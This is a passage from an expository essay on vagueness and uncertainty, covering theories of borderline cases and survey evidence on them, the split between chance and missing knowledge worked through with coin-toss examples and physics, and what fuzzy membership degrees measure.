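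The usual objection is that an exact degree is as arbitrary as a sharp cutoff. Nothing in how people use "tall" seems to determine that a man who measures 182 centimetres is tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.61. The function also has a sharp boundary at 190 centimetres, where men become completely tall. Halpern asks where such numbers come from, and doubts that replacing one vague statement with a range of precise ones solves the problem. Williams puts the complaint more bluntly, saying that degree theorists objected to drawing one boundary and then drew infinitely many.

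Smith replies that usage does not determine a single correct assignment of degrees of truth. Many assignments are acceptable, and they put the boundaries in different places, so there is no fact about whether the degree is 0.6 or 0.61. He regards this as a kind of looseness in language separate from vagueness. On every acceptable assignment, truth still changes gradually with height, which is what he wanted to explain.

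Dubois and colleagues reply more modestly that membership degrees are a convenient way to represent an order, so it matters mainly that the taller man gets the higher number. This makes 0.6 harmless, but it also removes much of its meaning. If we only rank men by height and by baldness, we can't tell whether a particular man is more tall than bald.

Another option is to replace the number with a range, such as 0.5 to 0.7, or with a fuzzy set of numbers. But the ends of the range are exact, so the same question arises about them.

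The objection is a case of higher-order vagueness, in which "borderline case" itself has borderline cases, and it affects supervaluationism too. A cutoff of 180 centimetres for "tall" is clearly admissible and one of 200 is clearly not, but some cutoffs in between, say 186, are unclear. A man of 185.5 centimetres is borderline if the 186 cutoff is admissible, but simply tall if neither it nor any other cutoff above his height is. Supervaluationists can say that "admissible" is also vague and sharpen it in the same way, but they then have to repeat this at the next level.

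The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers doubt higher-order vagueness is real because people never talk about borderline borderline cases. Others reply that people also avoid saying "I know that I know that I know", because it is confusing, not because it is meaningless. The second view seems better, since nobody can name the exact height at which men stop being clearly tall and become borderline.

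Smith's theory has another problem, which does not depend on exact numbers. Under his rules, if "He is tall" is half true, then "He is tall and not tall" is also half true. Williams finds this implausible. He prefers a theory that combines degrees of truth with supervaluationism, so that a statement's degree of truth depends on how many of the sharpenings make it true. If the three cutoffs above count equally, the man of 179 centimetres is tall to degree 1/3, but "He is tall or not tall" is completely true and "He is tall and not tall" is completely false.

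### Uncertainty about meaning

Peter Cheeseman, who defended probability against its rivals in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, defined vagueness as "uncertainty about meaning" and proposed to represent it by giving each possible meaning of a word a probability. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, written by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in the late 1980s, adopts his definition, although it is partly a reply to him.

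Their example is "Mary is young". Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that "young" means "25 or under", 0.5 that it means "30 or under" and 0.2 that it means "35 or under". If Mary is 28, the last two meanings apply to her, so "Mary is young" gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. At 33 she would get 0.2. In general,

young(*x*) = the sum of *m*(*A*) over all the meanings *A* that include the age *x*,

where *m*(*A*) is the probability that "young" means *A*. If the possible meanings fit inside one another, as they do here, the results form an ordinary membership function.

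Cheeseman took the 0.7 to be the probability that Mary is young, given that she is 28. Dubois and Prade object that once "young" has a definite meaning, a woman of 28 either is young or is not, so the probability can only be 0 or 1. The 0.7 comes from not having fixed the meaning.

Dubois and Prade allow the probabilities of the meanings to be either one person's subjective probabilities or the shares of people who understand the word in each way. If they are shares, nobody need be ignorant of anything. When 30% of a group use "young" for 25 and under, everyone in the group may still know exactly how they use the word. If they are subjective probabilities, there should be something the person is uncertain about. That could be what a particular speaker meant, and one can ask her. But Peirce argued that a speaker often has no settled habit for borderline cases, so she may have nothing to report.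 Insisting that there is still a correct meaning would mean accepting epistemicism.

### Different standards and poor estimates

Halpern's model separates two reasons why people describe the same thing differently. Two people looking at the same object in the same light may disagree about whether it is red because they have different standards for "red". They may also disagree about whether there are at least 20,000 people in a stadium because crowds are hard to count. Halpern calls both vagueness, but this report uses the term only for the disagreement about "red" and treats the other as missing knowledge.

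In his model, a complete description of a situation has an objective part and a subjective part for each person. The objective part might be a man's actual height. The subjective part includes how tall he looks to that person and what height she requires for "tall". Halpern then defines two operations:

- A person *reports* a statement if it is true, by her standards, in every plausible situation that fits her impressions.
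- A statement is *definitely* true for her if it is true in every situation with the same objective facts, whatever her impressions and standards.

Suppose her cutoff for "tall" is 180 centimetres and her estimates are always within 1 centimetre. A man who is 181.5 centimetres tall may look 180.5 to her. For all she knows, he could be only 179.5, so she does not report that he is tall. If he is 182 centimetres or taller, her estimate is at least 181, and she always reports it. So men between 180 and 182 centimetres are tall by her standards, but she may fail to say so. Williamson's model gives the same figures with a margin of 2 centimetres, and Halpern shows that the two agree whenever the statement depends only on objective facts. But the doubt in this example comes entirely from her estimates, so measuring the man with a tape would remove it.

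To find out whether standards also differ, one would tell everyone the man's exact height and see whether their reports still vary. This is close to the observation test. The test also works for one person over time, since Halpern allows a person's standards to change. He uses such changes to explain the sorites paradox. Someone who has just called a pile a heap would probably still call it a heap after it loses one grain. But if the questioner keeps removing grains and asking again, she will change her answer at some point, and that point may differ from day to day.

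Halpern assumes for simplicity that a person who knows all the objective facts is always ready to answer yes or no, but real people may decline to answer. He says the model could include "I'm not prepared to say" as a third answer, but admits that this doesn't settle when a person would start giving it, so the model describes disagreement better than it explains hesitation.

### How people judge borderline cases

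Several of these theories predict what people should say about borderline cases, and psychologists and philosophers have tried to test those predictions. For *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson (1999) gave questionnaires to students at Italian universities. Some students wrote down the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and others wrote down the greatest height at which it is false. In one study of 108 students, the average was 179.6 centimetres for the first group and 164.1 for the second. For "old", the averages were 77 and 62 years.

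A supervaluationist would expect such a gap, since on that theory it is neither true nor false that men in the middle are tall. Bonini and colleagues preferred an epistemic explanation. They suggested that people think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary, are unsure where it is and keep a safe distance from it. In support, they found similar gaps for phrases such as "average height among 30-year-old Italians", which have an exact value that most people don't know.

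The wording of the questions may have produced the gaps. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) point out in *Vagueness, Logic and Use* that the students first read a request for the smallest height, but then completed a sentence that asked only for a height at and above which men can truly be called tall. Someone who thinks men are tall from 170 centimetres could truthfully write 180, or even 500. When Serchuk and colleagues asked Canadian students only for the smallest or greatest height, the gap for "tall" reversed, with averages of 166.9 and 173.5 centimetres. Some answers varied enormously, so these figures do not support a rival theory either. Serchuk and colleagues also object that the question assumes there is a smallest height. A convinced epistemicist would have to leave it blank.

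Alxatib and Pelletier avoided asking for a boundary. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights appeared to range from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". The answers for the man of 5 feet 11 inches (about 180 centimetres) were:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
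|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The students were more likely to reject a statement than to accept its negation. Of them, 44.7% said it was false that he was tall, but only 25.0% said it was true that he was not tall. This fits theories on which a statement can be neither true nor false. It fits epistemicism less well, because students who thought there was an answer they didn't know could have ticked "can't tell", and few did.

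But no simple version of supervaluationism predicts that 44.7% of students would accept "He is tall and not tall", because that sentence is false on every sharpening. Of the 34 students who accepted it, 11 had rejected both "He is tall" and "He is not tall". Degree theorists can say that the contradiction is half true, but on the usual rules a conjunction can't be truer than either of its parts, so they also have trouble explaining those 11 students' answers.

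Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people switch between two readings of "tall". In a simple statement, people read it strictly, as "tall on every sharpening". A strict reading of "tall and not tall" would be a contradiction, so they read that phrase loosely, as "tall on some sharpenings and not on others", which is what it means to be a borderline case. The explanation is plausible, though Alxatib and Pelletier devised it after seeing results like these.

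Serchuk and colleagues also surveyed 350 students at the University of Calgary, with different results. They asked half the students to imagine a woman called Susan who was somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, and the other half to imagine her somewhere between clearly heavy and clearly not heavy. Only 19% called "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" (or the "heavy" version) true, and 56% called it false. More surprisingly, only 32% called "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" true. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both think that statement is true, so they have to say that most of the students misjudged it. The supervaluationist Rosanna Keefe had suggested that people hear it as "Either she is definitely rich or she is definitely not rich", which would be false.

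This survey offered six answers that correspond quite closely to the theories. For the plain statement that Susan is rich, or that she is heavy, 30% chose "not true, but also not false", 22% "partially true and partially false" and 9% "both true and false". Only 12% chose the epistemicist's answer, "true or false, but I don't know which". The remaining 28% called the statement either true or false. No theory matched the answers of a majority.

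Epistemicists can reply that a word might have a hidden boundary even if its speakers don't think it does. This is fair, so surveys cannot show whether a cutoff exists. But they do suggest that most people don't see a borderline case as a fact they have failed to find out.

### What the choice changes

The positions give different descriptions of the same measured man:

| Position | Is the man of 179 cm tall? | What the remaining doubt is |
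|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | Ignorance of the cutoff |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | Unfinished meaning, with no fact missing |
| Degree theory | Partly, perhaps to degree 0.45 | Hesitation over a partly true statement |
| Cheeseman's definition | Yes on some meanings of "tall", no on others | Uncertainty about which meaning applies |
| Halpern's model | It depends on who is judging, and when | Variation in standards |

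An epistemicist counts vagueness as missing knowledge, and so needs only two basic kinds of doubt, missing knowledge and chance. Listing vagueness separately is still useful, because collecting more data, the usual remedy for missing knowledge, won't help with it. An epistemicist can also say that a weather service put its threshold for "heavy rain" in the wrong place, if the service meant to match the ordinary meaning of "heavy". A supervaluationist considers all admissible thresholds equally correct.

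On all of these theories, measuring the man again would not tell us whether he is tall, and a clothing shop that wants to sort its customers can choose a cutoff. The theories also don't affect doubts about his height before anyone measures him, or about the height of a customer the shop picks at random. For these purposes, a person can mark a doubt as vague without deciding which theory is right.

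Attaching a number to the doubt makes it harder to stay neutral. Dubois and colleagues warn that people often confuse degrees of truth with degrees of uncertainty. If someone writes "tall: 0.45" beside the man's name, an epistemicist may read it as a 45% probability that he is above the hidden cutoff. A degree theorist may read it as a complete description of how tall he is, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. If the number is instead the share of people who would call him tall, a survey could show that it is wrong.

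## Separate chance from missing knowledge

The observation test does not separate chance from missing knowledge, but watching a coin toss closely does.

Suppose Ben watches Ana toss a fair coin, catch it on the back of one hand and cover it with the other. A minute later she uncovers the coin, and it shows heads.

| Moment | Chance of heads | Ben's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
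| After the coin has landed heads, under Ana's hand | 1 | 0.5 |
| After Ana lifts her hand | 1 | 1 |

Once the coin has landed, the outcome is no longer a matter of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance of any past event at 1, although it may have been lower beforehand. But Ben has learned nothing new, so his credence should stay at 0.5 until he sees the coin.

Randomness and uncertainty end together only for someone who sees the coin land, which is easy to miss when reading Pan and Xu's point about finished experiments. In this example, the randomness ended a minute before Ben's uncertainty did. If Ana had peeked, her uncertainty would have ended before his, although the chance was the same for both of them throughout.

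People often bet on results that are already settled but not yet known to them. The printer fixed a scratch card's result weeks ago, so the buyer is uncertain only because they haven't seen it. A ticket for tonight's lottery may have the same odds of winning, but its result still depends on chance because the draw hasn't happened.

### Two coins with the same credence

Ben's credence is 0.5 both before the toss and while the coin is covered, so you can't tell from his credence alone how much of his doubt is due to chance. The same problem can arise with two coins that nobody has tossed. Ben knows that coin A is fair. Coin B is bent, and its chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, which he considers equally likely.

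His credence in heads should be 0.5 for coin B too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness*, a person's credence should equal the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Statisticians can separate chance from ignorance with the law of total variance. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the score is its average squared distance from its mean, and for a coin whose chance of heads is *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*). A fair coin has the largest possible variance, 0.25, and a coin that is sure to land one way has a variance of zero. If Ben does not know *p*, then

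variance of the toss = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*,

where both terms on the right use his credences about *p*. The first term is the variance he would expect to be left with if someone told him *p*. Statisticians call it aleatory uncertainty. The second term comes from not knowing *p*, and they call it epistemic.

For coin A, *p* is certainly 0.5, so the sum is 0.25 + 0. For coin B, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 whichever way the coin is bent. Both possible values of *p* are 0.3 away from their average, so the variance of *p* is 0.3² = 0.09. The sum is 0.16 + 0.09, which is again 0.25.

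The coins differ in what Ben can learn by tossing them. If coin A lands heads, his credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. If coin B lands heads, he has evidence about the bend, because heads is four times as likely if the chance is 0.8 as if it is 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, his credence that the chance is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. His credence in heads on the next toss becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

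| Situation | Credence in heads | Chance term | Ignorance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A, next toss, whatever has happened so far | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin A, landed and covered | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coin B, before any toss | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Coin B, after one head | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| Coin B, after two heads | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| Coin B, after a head and a tail | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

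Ben can expect the ignorance term to shrink as he tosses coin B, to an average of 0.058 after one toss and 0.042 after two. It won't shrink every time. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the results cancel out and the term returns to its starting value. After a few dozen tosses, the ignorance term will almost certainly be close to zero, while the chance term will still be 0.16.

Ben can treat the coins alike when betting on a single toss, but he should not when betting on a series. The probability of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000 for coin A and about 1 in 19 for coin B. Chance acts separately on each toss, but if coin B is bent towards heads, the bend makes heads more likely on all ten.

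### Asking about more data and repeated trials

In real cases, people rarely have a list of the possible chances. They usually separate chance from missing knowledge by asking whether more data about the case would reduce the doubt, and whether repeated trials show a stable frequency. Both questions are useful, but neither is decisive.

More data would help Ben with the covered coin, since he could look under Ana's hand, and with coin B, since he could examine the bend or make test tosses. No ordinary data would help him predict the next toss of coin A. But the data may no longer exist, as with rain that nobody recorded three thousand years ago, so it is better to ask whether anyone could have found out, given the right access at the right time.

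Frequencies are evidence about chances, but they are not the same thing. A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, and John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000 coin tosses. An outcome can also have a chance even if the process that produces it happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with a bias of 2/3 towards heads. A sensible person who knows the bias has a credence of 2/3 in heads on the next toss, however few tosses anyone ever makes.

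The frequency also depends on what counts as repeating the trial. If Ben keeps tossing coin B, the share of heads will settle near 0.2 or 0.8. If he instead draws a new coin for every toss from a bag with equal numbers of coins bent each way, the share will settle near 0.5. The first frequency is a property of coin B, and the second of drawing and tossing coins from the bag. An insurer faces the same choice when it decides whether to base a driver's accident risk on all drivers, drivers her age or drivers with her record.

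### Orderly results and chance processes

Antony Eagle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on chance and randomness treats chance as a feature of a process and randomness as a feature of its product. A coin placed heads up on a table ends in the same position as a coin that was tossed and landed heads, but it did not get there by chance. Some people expect the results of chance to be disorderly, but a chance process can also produce orderly ones.

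Randomness in the sense of lacking a pattern has an exact definition, which Kolmogorov helped to develop in the 1960s. A sequence of 0s and 1s is random in this sense if its shortest description is about as long as the sequence itself. A description is a string of 0s and 1s from which a suitable computer program can rebuild the sequence. A sequence of a thousand 1s has a very short description, so it is not random. Most sequences are random, because there are too few short descriptions for them all. Fewer than one sequence in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than the sequence.

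A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, and every other particular sequence of twenty results is equally likely. Most of those sequences look disorderly, so a fair coin will probably produce a disorderly one, though an orderly one is possible.

A sequence can pass the frequency test even when no chance is involved. The Champernowne sequence lists the whole numbers one after another in binary: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. In the long run, half its digits are 1s, and every block of digits appears as often as any other block of the same length. But anyone who knows the rule can work out any digit in advance.

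Researchers sometimes need only a lack of pattern. In Eagle's example, a researcher who wants a random sample of people's incomes chooses everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. This rule is fixed, but it should give a fair sample because that digit presumably has nothing to do with their family's income. A lack of pattern is still good evidence of chance when someone has tossed a coin many times and knows nothing else about how the results arose.

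### What physics says about a coin toss

A coin in the air obeys Newton's laws, so even coin A may involve no chance. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's 1986 analysis of the toss. Keller imagined a very thin coin that turns end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it starts heads up, it lands heads when its number of turns is within a quarter of a whole number.

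Suppose such a coin is in the air for half a second. At 20 turns per second it makes 10 turns and lands heads, but at 21 it makes 10½ and lands tails. Few people could control their thumbs well enough to choose between these results. With a harder toss the coin spins faster and stays up longer, so an even smaller difference in spin changes the result. Keller proved that the coin becomes exactly fair only as its speed and spin grow without limit. But with a vigorous toss, launches that give heads and tails alternate so finely that almost any natural variation in people's tosses gives each result about half the time.

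A machine can remove most of that variation. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper. A coin it launched exactly the same way always landed the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004).

Real coins also wobble. In a 2007 paper, Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted that this makes a coin slightly more likely to land on the side it started on. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains this with geometry. If an arrow pointed straight out of the side that starts face up, its tip would move around a circle as the coin turned, and that side would usually face up for more than half of the circle.

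The size of the bias depends on the angle ψ between the arrow and the axis that it circles. For a vigorous toss with an angle between 45 and 90 degrees, Diaconis and his colleagues found that

probability of landing on the starting side = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot² ψ),

with the arcsine in radians. At 90 degrees the coin turns perfectly end over end and the probability is 0.5. At 80 degrees it is about 0.51, and at 60 degrees about 0.61. At angles below 45 degrees the coin never turns over at all. It can be hard to see this happening, and Holmes told Science News that she and her colleagues sometimes had "the complete impression" that a coin had turned over when it had not.

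They measured how coins wobbled in only 27 flips by people, filmed with a high-speed camera, and estimated that a coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on a much larger scale. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, caught them by hand and recorded the results on video.

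The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times (50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%) and on heads 175,421 times (50.0%). So they were slightly more likely to land on the side that was up at the start, but about equally likely to land on heads or tails.

The bias varied widely from person to person. One person's coins landed on the starting side 60.1% of the time and another's 48.7%. When Bartoš and colleagues left out the four people with the highest figures, the overall share fell to 50.6%. The bias also shrank as people kept tossing. The researchers estimated that the share began at about 51.5% and that about 10,000 tosses might remove almost all of the bias. Practice may make people's tosses less wobbly, but tiredness or waning attention could also explain the change.

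The main weakness is that the tossers knew what the experiment was testing, and nearly all of them were co-authors. Some could have influenced their tosses, even without meaning to. The researchers consider this unlikely because their audit of the videos found nothing suspicious and the result was close to a figure predicted years earlier. An experiment with tossers who did not know the hypothesis would be more convincing.

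A bias this small matters little in everyday life. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the starting side and made 1,000 one-dollar bets would gain about $19 on average. They recommend hiding the starting side when a toss decides something important. This prevents anyone from using the bias when they call heads or tails, although the toss is still just as biased.

If mechanics fixes the result when the coin leaves Ana's thumb, chance ended at that moment, not when the coin landed. Ben's doubt while the coin was in the air already came from missing knowledge. Someone might go further and say that the state of Ana's muscles fixed the launch, and that something earlier fixed that state.

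### Whether chance exists at all

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took this reasoning to its limit. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, including the future. On this view, probability only measures human ignorance, so coin A's variance before the toss would be 0 + 0.25, the same as when the coin is under Ana's hand.

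Laplace's argument depends on determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Roughly, under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Basic Chance Principle, if an outcome has some chance of happening, it happens in some possible future with the same past as ours. If the laws are deterministic and this future has to obey them, only one future is possible, so every chance is either 0 or 1.

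Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by tying chance to a less detailed description of the process. "A person tosses an ordinary coin vigorously" leaves out the exact spin, and tosses that fit this description land heads about half the time. Keller's analysis explains why that figure is stable. Laplace could have accepted all of this and still refused to call it chance, so this part of the dispute is largely about what the word "chance" should mean.

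De Finetti's view that all probabilities are degrees of belief does not depend on determinism. He showed how to do without unknown chances. Ben's credences for two tosses of coin B are 0.34 for two heads, 0.34 for two tails, and 0.16 each for heads then tails and tails then heads. His credence in heads on the first toss is 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.5. After seeing heads, his credence in another head is therefore 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. Bayes' theorem gave the same figure above, but this calculation reaches it without using a bend or a chance.

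Suppose that a person's credence in any series of coin tosses, however long, depends only on how many heads it contains and not on their order. De Finetti proved that this person's credences are then exactly what they would be if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. So we don't need to assume an unknown chance to calculate credences. But the theorem does not explain why a person should change their credences when the coin turns out to be bent, which someone who believes in chance can easily explain.

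Lewis thought that we cannot do without the idea. We think that a coin or a radioactive atom has a certain chance "quite regardless of what anyone may believe about it", he wrote, and if philosophers find this troublesome, that is no excuse for denying it. His Principal Principle, in symbols, is

*C*(*A* | the chance of *A* is *x*, and *E*) = *x*.

Here *C* is a reasonable person's credence before getting any evidence, and the bar means "given that". *E* can be any evidence that bears on *A* only through *A*'s chance. It can include the results of earlier tosses, but not a reliable tip about how the next toss will land.

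The principle implies that chances follow the rules of probability, because reasonable credences do. It also explains why the outcome is no longer a matter of chance once the coin has landed. Facts about the past always count as allowed evidence, so *E* can include the fact that the coin landed heads. Anyone who knows this has a credence of 1 in heads, so the principle requires the chance to be 1 as well.

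The Principal Principle runs into trouble if chances are only patterns in what actually happens. Suppose the chance of heads is the share of heads among all the tosses a coin will ever have, rounded to a simple number. The coin has had a few tosses so far, and the chance is 1/2. There is then a tiny chance that the next million tosses will all land heads. But if they did, almost all the coin's tosses would be heads, and the chance would never have been 1/2. Someone certain that the chance is 1/2 should therefore give this future zero credence, but the Principal Principle requires a small positive credence.

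Lewis and others responded by revising the principle so that a person's credence should match the chance of the outcome given that person's evidence, including any evidence about the chances themselves. This chance is zero for the million heads, so the contradiction disappears. For everyday predictions, the two versions give almost the same answers. But the principle describes what chance would have to be like if it existed, so a follower of de Finetti can accept it and still deny that chance exists.

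The best evidence that some events involve chance, and not just missing knowledge, comes from quantum mechanics. Physicists can prepare a particle so that its spin in one direction is certain, then measure its spin at right angles to that direction. In the standard theory, each of the two possible results has a probability of 0.5, and nothing about the particle beforehand determines which one will occur. In 1964 John Bell proved that a theory in which undiscovered properties of particles determine the results cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics unless it allows distant particles to influence each other. Experiments have confirmed those predictions.

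Bell's theorem still leaves room for deterministic theories in which distant particles influence each other, such as the one the physicist David Bohm published in 1952. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in its own branch of the universe, so it is unclear what would be left to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that physics provides enough evidence to make the existence of chance a defensible assumption. That seems right for radioactive atoms, but it is much less clear for coins, because the variation in a person's toss may not come from quantum events.

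### How the choice of model affects the split

Engineers have to decide how to treat uncertainty without knowing whether the world is deterministic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, argue that engineers should call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by collecting more data or refining their model, and aleatory if they don't. The same uncertainty can therefore change category when someone adopts a better model.

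The coin toss is a good example. Suppose Ben has not seen which side was up at the start, and that the coin has a 0.51 chance of landing on that side. Its chance of heads is then either 0.51 or 0.49. He can divide the same variance in different ways:

| What Ben's model includes | Chance term | Ignorance term |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the coin is fair | 0.25 | 0 |
| An unknown starting side | 0.2499 | 0.0001 |
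| An exact launch that fixes the result, which he has not measured | 0 | 0.25 |

His credence in heads is 0.5 in every row. *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a 2026 paper on statistical modelling, similarly calls the split "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". It adds that a modeller may also be unsure whether the model has the right variables and categories. For example, a model with only heads and tails leaves out the coin landing on its edge.

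The probability of an outcome can depend on how the random process is modelled, so saying that something happens "at random" does not determine its probability. Mathematicians have asked how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. Mahadevan and Yong report that John von Neumann is said to have answered 0.354 times the diameter. That is correct if every orientation in space is equally likely. If the coin spins end over end, far fewer orientations are possible, and the answer is about 0.577 times the diameter.

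A single quantity can also involve both chance and missing knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind pressing on a building. The wind varies from year to year, and engineers treat that variation as random, or aleatory. But they estimate how much it varies from a limited set of past measurements, so the estimate is uncertain too. More years of data would improve the estimate but wouldn't reduce the variation in the wind.

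The distinction may not affect a particular decision. *Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints*, a 2009 paper on designing buildings for earthquakes, concludes that the best decision depends only on the total uncertainty and on how that total changes over the building's lifetime. The distinction still partly matters to how the total changes, because new research can reduce ignorance about earthquakes while the building is standing. Ignorance can also affect many buildings at once. If engineers have underestimated the wind, every building that relies on their estimate is weaker than they think, just as a bend in coin B affects all ten tosses.

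Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition is useful for deciding what to study next, but less convincing as an account of what chance is. The wind does not become more random when an engineer runs out of money to measure it, and a radioactive atom would presumably have the same chance of decaying if nobody had a model of it. An "aleatory" label is easier to interpret if the modeller also states which facts the model leaves out.

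Machine-learning researchers widely use the split to judge how far to trust a model's predictions. A common method is to train several copies of a model and compare their probabilities. The average uncertainty within each copy counts as aleatory, although some of it may come from disagreement among the people who labelled the data. The disagreement between copies counts as epistemic, much like the variance of *p* for coin B. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split is too simple for the field and that researchers use it inconsistently. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual assumption that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would reduce. It also proves that training can destroy the useful disagreement between copies even when it correctly rewards accurate probabilities, so copies that agree may all lack the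 same knowledge.

### "I am 80% sure" and "there is an 80% chance"

People distinguish chance from missing knowledge in ordinary speech, often without noticing. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) found that speakers tend to use statements of confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", when they think they lack knowledge, and statements of likelihood, such as "there is an 80% chance", when they think the outcome is random. The pattern appeared in two years of *New York Times* articles and when the researchers asked people which wording sounded more natural for various events. Listeners took a statement of confidence to rest on the speaker's knowledge of the particular case, and a statement of likelihood to rest on how often such things happen.

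*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) begins with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where intelligence agents suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Obama later called it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound, so the uncertainty about that came from missing knowledge, like Ben's doubt about the covered coin. The outcome of the raid was uncertain in a different way, because it depended on events that had not happened yet.

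A speaker's wording is only a clue to where a doubt comes from, since it reflects how the speaker thinks about the doubt. A doctor may tell a patient there is a 30% chance that a lump is cancer. The lump already is or is not cancer, and a biopsy could probably show which, so the doubt comes from missing knowledge even though the word "chance" suggests randomness. The 30% may well come from how often such lumps turn out to be cancer.

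## Obtain a membership degree and say what it measures

If a witness to a robbery tells a police officer that the suspect is "short to degree 0.6", the officer can't use the number without knowing what it means. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, uses an example like this to explain why many Bayesian statisticians distrust fuzzy sets.

If 0.6 were a credence that the suspect is under 170 centimetres, a one-dollar betting ticket on that claim would be priced at 60 cents, and measuring him would settle the bet. A ticket on "the suspect is short" needs an extra rule, because he may be a borderline case. If the ticket wins when a randomly chosen passer-by calls him short, the 60-cent price reflects a prediction about passers-by. If it pays a fraction of a dollar equal to his degree of shortness, 60 cents may simply be the guaranteed payout. Lawry similarly points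 out that the usual betting argument for probability depends on every statement being either true or false.

### The statisticians' complaint

In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and that it can do anything the alternatives can, but better. Dubois and Prade report that Peter Cheeseman, who defined vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, called the new theories "at best unnecessary, and at worst misleading".

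Laviolette and Seaman (1994), in *The efficacy of fuzzy representations of uncertainty*, criticised five arguments that supporters of fuzzy sets had used:

- Imprecision is a property of the world outside the observer.
- Probability measures only objective uncertainty, so subjective uncertainty needs fuzzy sets.
- A theory of uncertainty should imitate how people behave, without telling them how they ought to behave.
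- Probability is not a field of study in its own right.
- Fuzzy set theory includes probability as a special case, so it is the richer theory.

They added their own charges that fuzziness is not a type of uncertainty distinct from probability and that fuzzy methods are far too complicated.

They were clearly right about the second argument, since a credence is a subjective probability. A supporter of fuzzy sets can accept their criticism that fuzziness is not a distinct type of uncertainty and still want a number for it, because a borderline case need not involve any uncertainty in Hubbard's sense.

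Anyone who uses a membership degree needs to say what the number means. In *Vagueness and Bayesian Probability*, Wilson (1994) accused Laviolette and Seaman of misleading comments about Bayesian probability, but he too treated the interpretation of membership functions as a problem. The review *Measurement of Membership Functions* emphasises that different interpretations call for different ways of obtaining the number.

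### Similarity to a clear case

With the straight-line function used earlier, which rises from 0 at 170 centimetres to 1 at 190, a man of 182 centimetres is tall to degree 0.6. One way to arrive at this figure is to ask how similar he is to someone who is clearly tall. Dubois and colleagues describe the method, which has three steps:

1. Choose the heights that are clearly tall, such as 190 centimetres and above.
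2. Choose a scale of similarity between heights, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for indistinguishable.
3. Give each man the greatest similarity between his height and any clearly tall height.

Suppose similarity falls steadily from 1 for equal heights to 0 for heights 20 centimetres apart. The man of 182 centimetres is 8 centimetres below the nearest clearly tall height, so his degree is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If similarity instead reaches 0 at 40 centimetres apart, his degree is 0.8, and a man of 165 centimetres, who is clearly not tall, gets 0.375 on this second scale. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method rules this out, so the modeller has to choose the scale sensibly.

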